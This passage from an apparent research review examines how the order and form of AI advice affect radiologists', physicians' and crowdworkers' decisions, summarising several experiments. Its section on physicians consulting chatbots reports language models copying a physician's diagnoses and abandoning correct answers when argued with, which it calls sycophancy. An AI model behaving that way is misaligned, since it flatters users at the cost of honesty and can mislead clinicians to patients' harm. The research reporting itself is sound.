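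A second round that makes people more sceptical would therefore have lowered accuracy in many of these experiments, unless it made them much better at choosing what to reject. People may choose badly partly because they never find out how good the AI is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had a condition in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Relative to whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, human–AI combinations performed somewhat better with this feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17). The gap was wider when the AI also explained its predictions (0.30 against −0.31).

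None of these studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could be responsible. Feedback can also mislead people, as it seems to have done with Green and Chen's pretrial participants. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help mainly when it is prompt and accurate and people can see the facts that predict the outcome. A pathologist who gets an exact cell count the same day has prompt, accurate feedback, but a loan officer may wait three years to learn whether a borrower repaid.

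## Deciding before or after the AI: radiologists reading X-rays and mammograms

Much of the evidence on the decide-first and score-first orders comes from crowdworkers who were new to the task and had no established working habits. Radiologists read images all day, and a hospital that buys an AI tool must choose whether to show its marks as soon as the image opens or only after the radiologist has recorded an answer. Researchers have tried both orders with dog X-rays, mammograms and prostate scans. Radiologists reading the dog X-rays ignored nearly everything the AI showed them after they had answered. Radiologists reading mammograms abandoned a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

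### Thirty-three questions about each dog

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) worked with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays and marked 33 possible findings on each as present or absent. The AI gave a confidence percentage for each finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight marked all 33 findings first, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could change any answer.

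The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's 91% of the time in the score-first order and 89% in the decide-first order. Both figures are high mainly because most findings were absent and neither the radiologist nor the AI reported them. The AI flagged only 11% of the findings, so a radiologist who left every answer at the default "no" would also have matched it 89% of the time. Agreement on the flagged findings is more informative. Radiologists reported 71% of these in the score-first order and 65% in the decide-first order, a difference that is significant at the study's lenient threshold of 0.1 (p = 0.07).

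Fogliato and colleagues also found a way to isolate the effect of the triangle. A finding that the AI rates at 59% should look much like one that it rates at 61%, but only the one at 61% gets a triangle. If radiologists report many more findings just above 60% than just below it, the triangle is the likely reason. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points when radiologists saw the score first and 11 when they decided first. In the raw figures, score-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below 60% and 48% of those just above it, while decide-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%.

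The decide-first group's 11-point jump is surprisingly large, because its members made nearly all their decisions before they saw any triangles. They later added 47 flagged findings, only about 4% of those they judged, so unless these additions clustered near the 60% mark, much of the jump was there before the AI's output appeared. Perhaps the findings just above the mark were easier to see. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is therefore a safer estimate of the effect of showing the triangles first.

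The same 47 additions allow a rough estimate of how much deciding first reduced the AI's influence. Without them, the decide-first group would have reported about 61% of the flagged findings. It reported 65% after seeing the AI's output, and the group that saw the output from the start reported 71%. If the two groups would have read the images alike without the AI, deciding first removed more than half of the AI's effect on flagged findings. That is a large assumption because one group had eleven people and the other had eight.

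### Seventy changes in 10,560 judgements

The radiologists who decided first changed 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's output. Sixty-five of the changes moved towards the AI's output, about 5% of the cases in which it had differed from their initial judgement. Fogliato and colleagues had expected more changes.

Five per cent seems too low, because the AI was not usually wrong when it disagreed with the radiologists. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 other radiologists had reported it. By that standard, the AI was right on 94% of findings and the decide-first radiologists on 90%. Each finding was a yes-or-no question, so exactly one side was right in any disagreement, and the four-point gap implies that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained at the end.

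The radiologists were also much more willing to add a finding than to drop one. By a rough estimate from the published percentages, they added about one in ten of the flagged findings they had left out. They dropped only 18, or one in forty, of the roughly 770 findings they had reported but the AI had not flagged. Yet the AI was right most often in these cases. It missed only 18% of the findings that the panel considered real, so at most about 130 of the 770 could have been real, and the rest, more than four-fifths, were false alarms.

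The screen's design may explain some of this. A red triangle marked each finding the AI had detected, so to see that the AI disagreed with a finding she had reported, a radiologist had to notice that the triangle was missing or read the confidence figure. With nearly four disagreements per image spread across 33 questions, this took some effort, and many radiologists spent little time on the AI's output.

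The panel is an imperfect standard, however. Fogliato and colleagues deliberately chose images on which its members had disagreed, and a finding counts as absent even if four of twelve experts saw it, so some findings counted as false alarms may have been real.

### What the order did to accuracy

For a fairer test of accuracy, the researchers looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least.

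| Accuracy on the clearest findings | Score-first order | Decide-first order |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Deciding first raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. By the break-even condition, deciding first therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. The AI was right on 94% of all findings, and at that rate deciding first would lower overall accuracy by between one and two points. Neither gap in the table is large enough to rule out chance, and over all 33 findings the two groups were almost equally accurate (91% and 90%). Green and Chen's crowdworkers had done slightly better when they decided first, so the evidence on accuracy is weak and mixed.

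The order mattered less for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged critical findings in the score-first order and 65% in the decide-first order. For the other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists examined the images more carefully themselves when a mistake could kill the animal. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

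Recording a first answer did not seem to slow participants down, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a study of this size could easily miss a delay of half a minute.

The radiologists who decided first rated the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the group that saw the score first. They also gave it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2. The gap between the groups' usefulness ratings grew from under 10 percentage points on the first five images to about 30 on the last five. If that trend continued in daily work, radiologists could soon be clicking through the second round without reading the AI's output.

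Radiologists could also reconsider by saying they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. When those in the score-first group reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the decide-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a sign that people who saw the AI's output from the start gave it more thought. The estimates are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

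The setting was also simpler than a clinic. The radiologists had one image per dog and no medical history, and they knew that no treatment depended on their answers. The experiment dates from 2022, and 11 of the 19 radiologists had never worked with AI tools. People who now use these tools every day may be quicker to accept or dismiss a correction.

### Mammograms with altered advice

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026) found much more revision. In the experiment, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without help, with an AI's recommendation, and with the recommendation plus a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows which parts of the image most influenced the AI. The recommendation was a category similar to those in BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Neighbouring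 categories can lead to different care, such as a follow-up scan in six months or a biopsy now.

The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. According to *AI can mislead radiologists*, AuntMinnieEurope's account of the study, the radiologists saw some of these altered cases in the score-first order and others in the decide-first order. In the score-first order, they followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). In the decide-first order, they changed a correct first answer to the wrong category in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The researchers call the first kind of error automation bias and the second anchoring, but a radiologist who gives up her first answer for the AI's is not anchored on her first answer, and the AI's category influences her in both orders.

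On these figures, deciding first gave the radiologists almost no protection, but the comparison is too imprecise to establish that. Even if all 360 cases were independent, the true difference could range from about 8 points in favour of seeing the score first to 12 in favour of deciding first. The range is wider still because the cases came from only six people.

The two percentages also measure slightly different things. The 36.1% may overstate the advice's influence, because experts often differ by one category and some score-first radiologists may have chosen the altered category anyway. The 33.9% understates it, because it leaves out cases in which a radiologist's first answer was already wrong and the altered advice confirmed it. Those cases are still among the 180, so radiologists must have abandoned more than 33.9% of their correct first answers. If their first answers were right 86%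 of the time, which was their unaided accuracy on the other mammograms, they abandoned about 39% of the correct ones.

Pesapane and colleagues nonetheless propose a workflow that begins with an unaided reading and a written record of it, followed by training on how AI fails and on past disagreements with it. The record would let a hospital find out which answers its radiologists changed and whether they should have. But radiologists in the decide-first cases had already read the image unaided and still changed some correct answers. Any protection would therefore have to come mainly from the training, which the experiment did not test.

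### Heatmaps

With heatmaps on the screen, the rate of following wrong advice fell to 17.8% in the score-first order, and the rate of wrong revisions fell to 17.2% in the decide-first order. A better explanation appeared to reduce these errors far more than a change of order did, though some of the improvement probably had other causes.

The radiologists read the same 200 mammography examinations in three sessions, always with the heatmaps last. By then they had seen each examination twice and had some experience of the AI's mistakes. The gaps of at least a month between sessions limited what they could remember, but didn't prevent them from learning from the earlier sessions. The study's statistical models also give a smaller effect. The adjusted odds ratios of 0.56 and 0.61 would bring both error rates down to roughly 24%, a reduction of about a third.

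The way the researchers created the errors may have helped too. They changed the AI's category, but the heatmap shows what influenced the network. Suppose the network found nothing worrying and the researchers raised its category by one. If the heatmap still reflected the original output, it would have highlighted no obvious lesion, and an attentive radiologist could have noticed the contradiction. When a real AI mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, it highlights the shadow, so the heatmap matches the category. Rastogi and colleagues' flipped predictions had a similar weakness.

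Other research on explanations is less encouraging. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 pilot study, varied the explanations accompanying an AI's suggestions on 15 mammograms and also showed some participants videos about the strengths or pitfalls of medical AI. Radiologists tended to follow the suggestions whether they were right or wrong, whatever explanation or video they had seen. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes a randomised study in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points and explanations did not reverse the drop. It also cites evidence that heatmaps on chest X-rays often highlight the wrong place.

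For heatmaps to pass the break-even test, radiologists must also keep following most good advice when they see them. On the mammograms with unaltered advice, accuracy was 86.2% without help and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, so radiologists still used some of the advice. Isolating the effect of the heatmaps requires radiologists' accuracy with the AI but no heatmaps, which AuntMinnieEurope's account doesn't include.

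### Prostate scans

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with the same eight radiologists, who looked for significant cancers on MRI scans of the prostate. In the first, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis and its outline of any suspected tumour, and gave a final answer. Biopsies had established which patients had cancer, so measuring accuracy did not require a vote among experts.

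The radiologists were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% after the second round. The AI was right 69.3% of the time. The radiologists disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 cases and switched to its answer in 37, which corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 8. They kept their own answer in the other 144, and 80 of those answers were wrong.

The radiologists were somewhat selective, switching to the AI's answer in 27% of the disagreements in which it was right and 11% of those in which it was wrong. They ended with the right answer in 93 of the 181 disagreements. They would have been right in 72 if they had never switched and in 109 if they had always switched. The people who compared faces in Kokje and colleagues' experiment were similarly selective but switched much more often.

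A second round that depends on disagreement also missed most of the mistakes. The radiologist and the AI started with the same wrong diagnosis in 112 cases, and no radiologist corrected any of them. Those cases make up more than half of the 203 mistakes that remained at the end. Alerts that appear only when the AI disagrees, like those in some live breast-screening programmes, would not flag these errors.

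In the second experiment, at least 30 days later, the radiologists saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. Before beginning, they also saw how their accuracy in the first experiment, both alone and after seeing the AI's diagnosis, compared with the AI's. They agreed with the AI in 78.4% of cases, up from 75.5% for their final answers in the first experiment.

That increase is weak evidence about the effect of the order, because the feedback changed at the same time and half of the 100 patients were new. The AI was also more accurate on this set (76%), which could raise agreement without any change in how the radiologists used it. On the 50 patients who appeared in both experiments, the radiologists were right 65.7% of the time when they decided first and 64.7% when they saw the AI's answer first, while the AI was right 70% of the time. The changes in order and feedback could still have had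 opposite effects on accuracy that cancelled out.

The feedback did not improve the radiologists' opinion of the AI. They rated its accuracy 2.4 out of 5 on average after the first experiment and 2.1 after the second, when they had seen figures comparing its results with their own. Some of their complaints were specific, such as its poor performance in one part of the prostate and on low-quality images. Radiologists who have seen an AI make a mistake they would never make may not be persuaded by figures on its average performance.

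Deciding first might still have an advantage that individual accuracy does not measure. If several radiologists form their own views before seeing the AI's answer, they may make different mistakes, which a majority vote can correct. In the first experiment, a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final answers was right for 73.3% of patients, more than the AI alone. In the second, the vote was right for 75%, slightly less than the AI. Fogliato and colleagues' score-first radiologists also agreed with one another more than the decide-first group did, which would be expected if they relied on the same AI answers. But on the 50 shared patients, the vote was right for 36 after deciding first and 35 after seeing the AI first.

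### Why the amount of revision differed so much

The three experiments count revisions in different ways, so their percentages need some care.

| Images | Cases counted | Changed to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays | About 1,200 disagreements | 65 (5%) |
| Prostate scans | 181 disagreements | 37 (20%) |
| Prostate scans | 72 disagreements in which the AI was wrong | 8 (11%) |
| Mammograms | 180 cases with altered advice | 61 (34%) |

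Different ways of counting do not explain the gap. The mammogram figure covers only wrong advice, which radiologists with any skill should accept less often than advice in general, as those who read the prostate scans did.

A more promising explanation is the size of the change that the AI's advice called for. The altered mammogram advice was always one category away from the AI's original recommendation, so it was often close to the radiologist's own answer too. A radiologist who hesitates between two neighbouring categories can reasonably let a second opinion decide. By contrast, to accept the AI's answer on a dog's X-ray when it disagreed with hers, a radiologist had to change a finding from absent to present, or the reverse. People guessing ages in Rader and colleagues' study were also more willing to follow advice close to their first guess. A second round may therefore offer the least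 protection against small, plausible errors.

The number of questions on the screen probably mattered as well. The prostate experiment also asked for a yes-or-no answer, but only one per patient, and the AI's diagnosis was hard to overlook. Radiologists in that experiment changed their answers in 20% of disagreements, four times the rate for dog X-rays. Neither explanation is certain, because the experiments also differed in the disease, the AI and the people.

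The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years in the job, but experience explains less than one might expect. Inexperienced readers do seem easier to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans. When an AI put false marks on scans, the share that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Rosbach and colleagues also found that pathologists with more experience and more confidence in their own ability depended less on the AI. But the most experienced mammography radiologists made wrong revisions in 28% of the altered cases, compared with 38% for the least experienced, though each of these groups had only two people.

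Trust in the tool is another possible explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The veterinary radiologists did not have an introduction like this. By the panel's standard, about half of the AI's red triangles were false alarms, and some radiologists complained of searching for things that were not there. They may have learned to ignore both the triangles and the AI's judgement that a finding was absent, which was much more reliable.

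An AI that wrongly finds nothing creates a different danger, because it may stop a radiologist from searching. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a 2026 eye-tracking study in which the AI missed some cancers. Radiologists caught 71% of those cancers without the AI but only 39% with it, and they spent less time looking at them when they had the AI. Deciding first should help, because the radiologist finishes searching before seeing the AI's result, but the veterinary experiment showed no sign of this benefit. When the AI missed one of the clearest findings, radiologists also overlooked it 27% of the time in the score-first order and 25% in the decide-first order. But both groups had to answer a question about every finding, so the checklist may have kept the score-first radiologists searching too.

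In a direct test, the same radiologists would read the same mammograms and decide before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers would vary whether the AI was wrong by one category or several, and whether its advice appeared alone or among thirty other marks.

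## Answering, consulting a chatbot and answering again: doctors and test-takers

The AI tools in the radiology experiments gave a mark, a category or a percentage, and radiologists mostly had to work out the reasons for themselves. A chatbot built on a large language model explains its answer in sentences, and a doctor can question it. According to *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 66% of American physicians use such models, and they routinely consult them for second opinions. A physician who forms a view and then asks a chatbot follows the decide-first order. But if she includes her view in the question, she can influence the chatbot's answer.

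### Two diagnoses and a written comparison

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, adapted GPT-4 for this kind of consultation with a long set of written instructions. Seventy physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

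In the score-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. In the decide-first group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case and their answer, read the AI's opinion, and either kept or revised their answer.

The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently and then compare its opinion with the physician's in a table. The table listed the candidate diagnoses and showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each one, with short comments on the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then discuss the case with the chatbot.

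| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the decide-first group's first answers, so part of that group's rise to 82% could be due to a second look at the case. But the score-first group did at least as well with no earlier answers to revise, so a second look is unlikely to explain most of the benefit.

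The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI's opinion first. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and six physicians in the decide-first group did not always follow the instructions. If the difference is real, anchoring on the AI may have helped, because its answers were better than the physicians' own.

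In the decide-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. The physicians therefore gained far more from the AI's good advice than they lost from its bad advice. Still, neither group outscored the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier trial on managing patients' care.

### What a comparison adds to a score

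A loan officer who estimated 40% and then sees a score of 70% learns how far apart she and the model are, but not which facts explain the difference. When a physician has proposed heart failure and the AI a blood clot in the lung, the AI's table lists the findings for and against both diagnoses, and she can check each one against the case. If people anchor because they recall mostly the evidence that fits their first answer, this is the kind of help they need. It resembles structured reflection, except that the AI makes the list and the physician can skim it.

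The trial does not show that the comparison caused the improvement, because no group received the AI's diagnoses without the comparison. Physicians in the score-first group, who could choose whether to read the comparison, scored at least as well as those who saw it automatically.

An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4, so Everett and colleagues credit their design for the benefit they found. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used a chatbot, versus 8% in the new one, and the earlier trial's researchers suspected that poor prompting had limited the benefit. Physicians in the new trial were all told to paste in the whole case, which may have been enough to get a good answer.

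### When the AI copies the physician

Comparing two opinions is most useful when they are independent, and in the decide-first group they often weren't. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. In the decide-first group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. To see how often this would happen by coincidence, they compared physicians' answers with lists the AI had produced for the score-first group, before it had any human answer to copy. Only 3% of those lists contained all three diagnoses. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

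Researchers call a related tendency sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. One likely cause is training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly, since people often prefer agreement.

An AI's agreement is less informative when it copies the physician's diagnosis. Suppose an independent AI would list a physician's preferred diagnosis 80% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which should raise her confidence from 50% to 80%. Now suppose the AI copies her in half the cases. It will agree 90% of the time when she is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% of the time when she is wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The ratio falls to 1.5, which justifies only 60% confidence. A physician who does not know about the copying will be more confident than she should be, which is another case of false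 confirmation. In the trial's survey, 97% of the decide-first group agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found the same problem when they ran the trial's cases through GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When the prompt included the physician's answer, the share of GPT-4o's lists that contained at least three of the physician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

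The researchers also compared GPT-4o with newer models on 61 published cases. When they gave GPT-4o a physician's list that left out the correct diagnosis, it became 30 percentage points less likely to include that diagnosis in its own list. The drop for GPT-5 was about 10 points with step-by-step reasoning switched off and between 2 and 4 points at the higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro showed almost no drop.

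Models that copy less can be harder to correct. Lopez and colleagues gave the models arguments for right and wrong diagnoses, written as if by a physician. GPT-4o accepted every valid correction, but it abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the argument favoured a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning abandoned 6–7% of its correct diagnoses but accepted only about 27% of valid corrections. If a physician argues with GPT-4o until it agrees, its agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the physician was right.

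In tests on three newer models, telling the models that the physician was unsure of her reasoning recovered the correct diagnoses that a misleading list had displaced. Lopez and colleagues also recommend that, when a model tends to conform to the physician's view, physicians get the AI's opinion before entering their own. Software could request that opinion in the background and hide it until the physician has recorded her answer, so neither opinion influences the other.

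### Chest pain, before and after advice

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether physicians would change their answers after reading GPT-4's advice, and whether the advice would worsen racial or gender bias. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk, where to send the patient and how to treat the condition. After answering each question, they consulted GPT-4 and could change their answer. They read a prepared GPT-4 response for the first two questions and chatted freely with the model for the last two.

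The share of correct answers rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. This is a net gain of about 35 correct answers out of 200, so physicians must have changed at least that many answers, though the averages don't show how many physicians changed one. Goh and colleagues conclude that physicians do not simply anchor on their first decisions. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, had kept almost all of their first decisions.

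Much of the improvement came from the question of where to send the patient. At first only 12% of physicians gave the right answer, an immediate referral to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days and 26% chose a return visit in a week. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department. But when the researchers put the case to ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have reinforced the wrong answer most physicians had first given.

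The advice barely changed the gap in accuracy between the two patients, which was 16 percentage points before and 15 after. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' decisions, but physicians in this trial answered more accurately for the Black woman. Because race and sex varied together, the trial cannot separate their effects. With only 25 physicians per group, it may also have been too small to detect a moderate change in bias. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the advice and how much from a second look.

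### Wrong advice with a convincing source

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how physicians handle an AI's mistakes. 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an answer from a system that used the open model Llama 4 Scout to search medical texts and cite its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then revise their own.

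Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they consulted the AI. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

| Physician's judgement of the sources | Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice |
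|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 35% (8 of 23) |
| None supports it | 34% (17 of 50) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Physicians had to check the sources in this second round, and this worked well when they found no support for a wrong answer. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. The sources did not necessarily cause this. A physician who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have read a vague passage as support for it, which would be confirmation bias in favour of the advice. Either way, checking sources offers little protection if reviewers misjudge what the sources support.

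Experience may also affect who benefits. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, found that lists of diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Much of that benefit disappeared when the lists were biased.

### Logic questions and jars of chickpeas

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether changing the form of a chatbot's advice would help people judge when to follow it. Their 400 participants, recruited online, each answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated from photographs how many items were in two jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. After each answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose between right and wrong advice at random, so the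 advice on the logic questions was right about half the time, regardless of GPT-4o's actual accuracy.

The control group saw plain advice, an answer with an explanation. The other three groups saw one of these versions:

- **Disclaimer:** The advice ended with a reminder to verify the information because the chatbot might not know the full context.
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** A language model writes in small pieces, each a word or part of one, and calculates a probability for each piece. The researchers marked pieces in red if the logarithm of this probability was below −1, which means a probability under about 37%. They used pink for those below −0.5, or about 61%.
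- **Implicit answer:** The advice left out the conclusion. For a logic question, it argued for an option without naming it. For a jar, it gave the volumes of the jar and of a single chickpea or jellybean but left the final calculation to the participant.

The table covers only cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. Over-reliance is the share of unhelpful advice that people followed, and under-reliance is the share of helpful advice that they did not follow. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it.

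| Form of advice | Over-reliance, logic | Under-reliance, logic | Over-reliance, jars | Under-reliance, jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced over-reliance. People also seemed to reject more good advice, though that increase could be due to chance. By the break-even condition, highlighting would raise accuracy only if the AI were right in less than about 56% of disagreements, and the implicit answer only if it were right in less than about 70%. The real limits are probably lower, because Bo and colleagues also count a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance, and such a switch doesn't reduce accuracy. Participants' accuracy on these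 questions rose from 36% to 46% after the advice, and no version differed significantly from the plain one.

The disclaimer did best on the logic questions, where both kinds of error fell. People followed good advice at 1.17 times the rate of bad advice in the control group and at 1.62 times the rate with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). But Bo and colleagues did not adjust for the many comparisons they made, and no version significantly improved this ratio for the jars. They also warn that the disclaimer's effect may fade with repetition.

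With the jars, the implicit answer raised under-reliance from 20% to 55%. The paper gives a p-value of 0.17, surprisingly high for such a large difference, but the rise was clearly significant when the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as following it. Many people apparently didn't think the final calculation was worth the effort.

### Confidence after a second answer

Participants rated their confidence before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more on average when people were wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they were right to. Among the individual groups, this pattern was statistically significant only with highlighting, which was meant to make people more careful. The disclaimer worked better, in that people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. With plain advice or the implicit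 answer, there was no clear difference.

For the jars, the implicit answer was the only version with which confidence rose significantly more after a right choice than after a wrong one. Relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, people given this version also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did.

### What the first answer hides

Because everyone answered before seeing the advice, Bo and colleagues could identify who gave up a right answer and who rejected a useful correction. But they could not test whether answering first protects people from bad advice, because no group saw the advice from the start. They required a first answer partly because crowdworkers who see advice immediately have little reason to think about the question. People who ask a chatbot before trying a problem themselves may therefore follow bad advice more often than the control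 group did. A disclaimer might also help them more or less than it helped the participants in this study.

The payment rule may also have distorted the second answers. Participants could earn one bonus for a correct first answer and another for a correct second answer. Someone torn between options A and C could choose A first and C second to improve their chance of earning at least one bonus. If the AI had recommended C, this hedge would look like reliance on its advice.

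All the models that advised people in these experiments are well behind the best models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Goh and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2023, Everett and colleagues used their adapted version in the winter of 2024–25, and Bo and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Even the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models that Lopez and colleagues tested are no longer the latest.

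If newer models give wrong advice less often, a second round of deliberation has fewer mistakes to prevent, but those that remain may be harder to catch. *First, do NOHARM* warns that a model's high accuracy can make people more likely to accept its errors without noticing.

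## Questions, written reasons and corrections after the AI has answered

Once a loan officer has seen the model's score, she can no longer form a view without it, so it is too late to make her wait for the score or give her own answer first. Before her decision becomes final, the bank can still require her, for example, to write down her reasons, answer a question about the AI's reasoning, or correct whatever she thinks is wrong. Experiments with these three requirements have had quite different results, partly because some designs give extra work to everyone and others only to people who disagree with the AI.

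### Reasons for every decision

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested written reasons in a data science course at an American university. Students spent 20 minutes writing a proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. Of the flawed suggestions, one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended an irrelevant data source, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one moved the hypothesis behind a long background section. Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes.

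The researchers assigned 196 students at random to three groups. One group accepted or rejected each of eight suggestions. Another did the same and wrote a brief reason for every decision. The "batch" group could accept all eight, reject all eight or accept some. A configuration error stopped students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so only the initial choices are usable for this group.

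| | Decisions without reasons | Decisions with reasons | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% | – |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% | – |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% | 32% |

Writing reasons helped students tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, rather than just making them accept fewer. Since half the suggestions were flawed, the figures work out to 58% correct choices without reasons and roughly 72% with them. Acceptance fell for each of the four flawed suggestions, while the small rise for sound ones could be due to chance. Because the requirement caused no measurable loss of good advice, it passes the break-even test.

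That conclusion is less secure for a more accurate AI. The margin of error includes a fall of about five points in the acceptance of sound suggestions. A loss of that size hardly matters when half the suggestions are flawed, but if 95% were sound, a loss of only 1.3 points would cancel the gain. Students might also search less carefully if flaws were rare.

It is also unclear why the reasons helped. Students who did not accept everything spent a median of about five minutes deciding when asked for reasons and two minutes when not. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of writing from the effect of the time it took, and that students may have taken the request for reasons as a hint that some suggestions were bad. They still conclude that stating a reason is what helped, because eight separate decisions did not reduce blanket acceptance compared with the batch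 design. But eight clicks take only seconds, so that comparison does not rule out time as the explanation.

Many of the reasons were poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote something like "worth adding" or "extra evidence always nice", and some students gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for every flawed suggestion. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false, while 24 objected that it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it. Eighteen of those 24 gave no other reason. Rejecting the theory was the right decision in this experiment, but some of these students might have rejected a genuine theory on the same grounds, which would be confirmation bias.

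### Questions about the AI's plan

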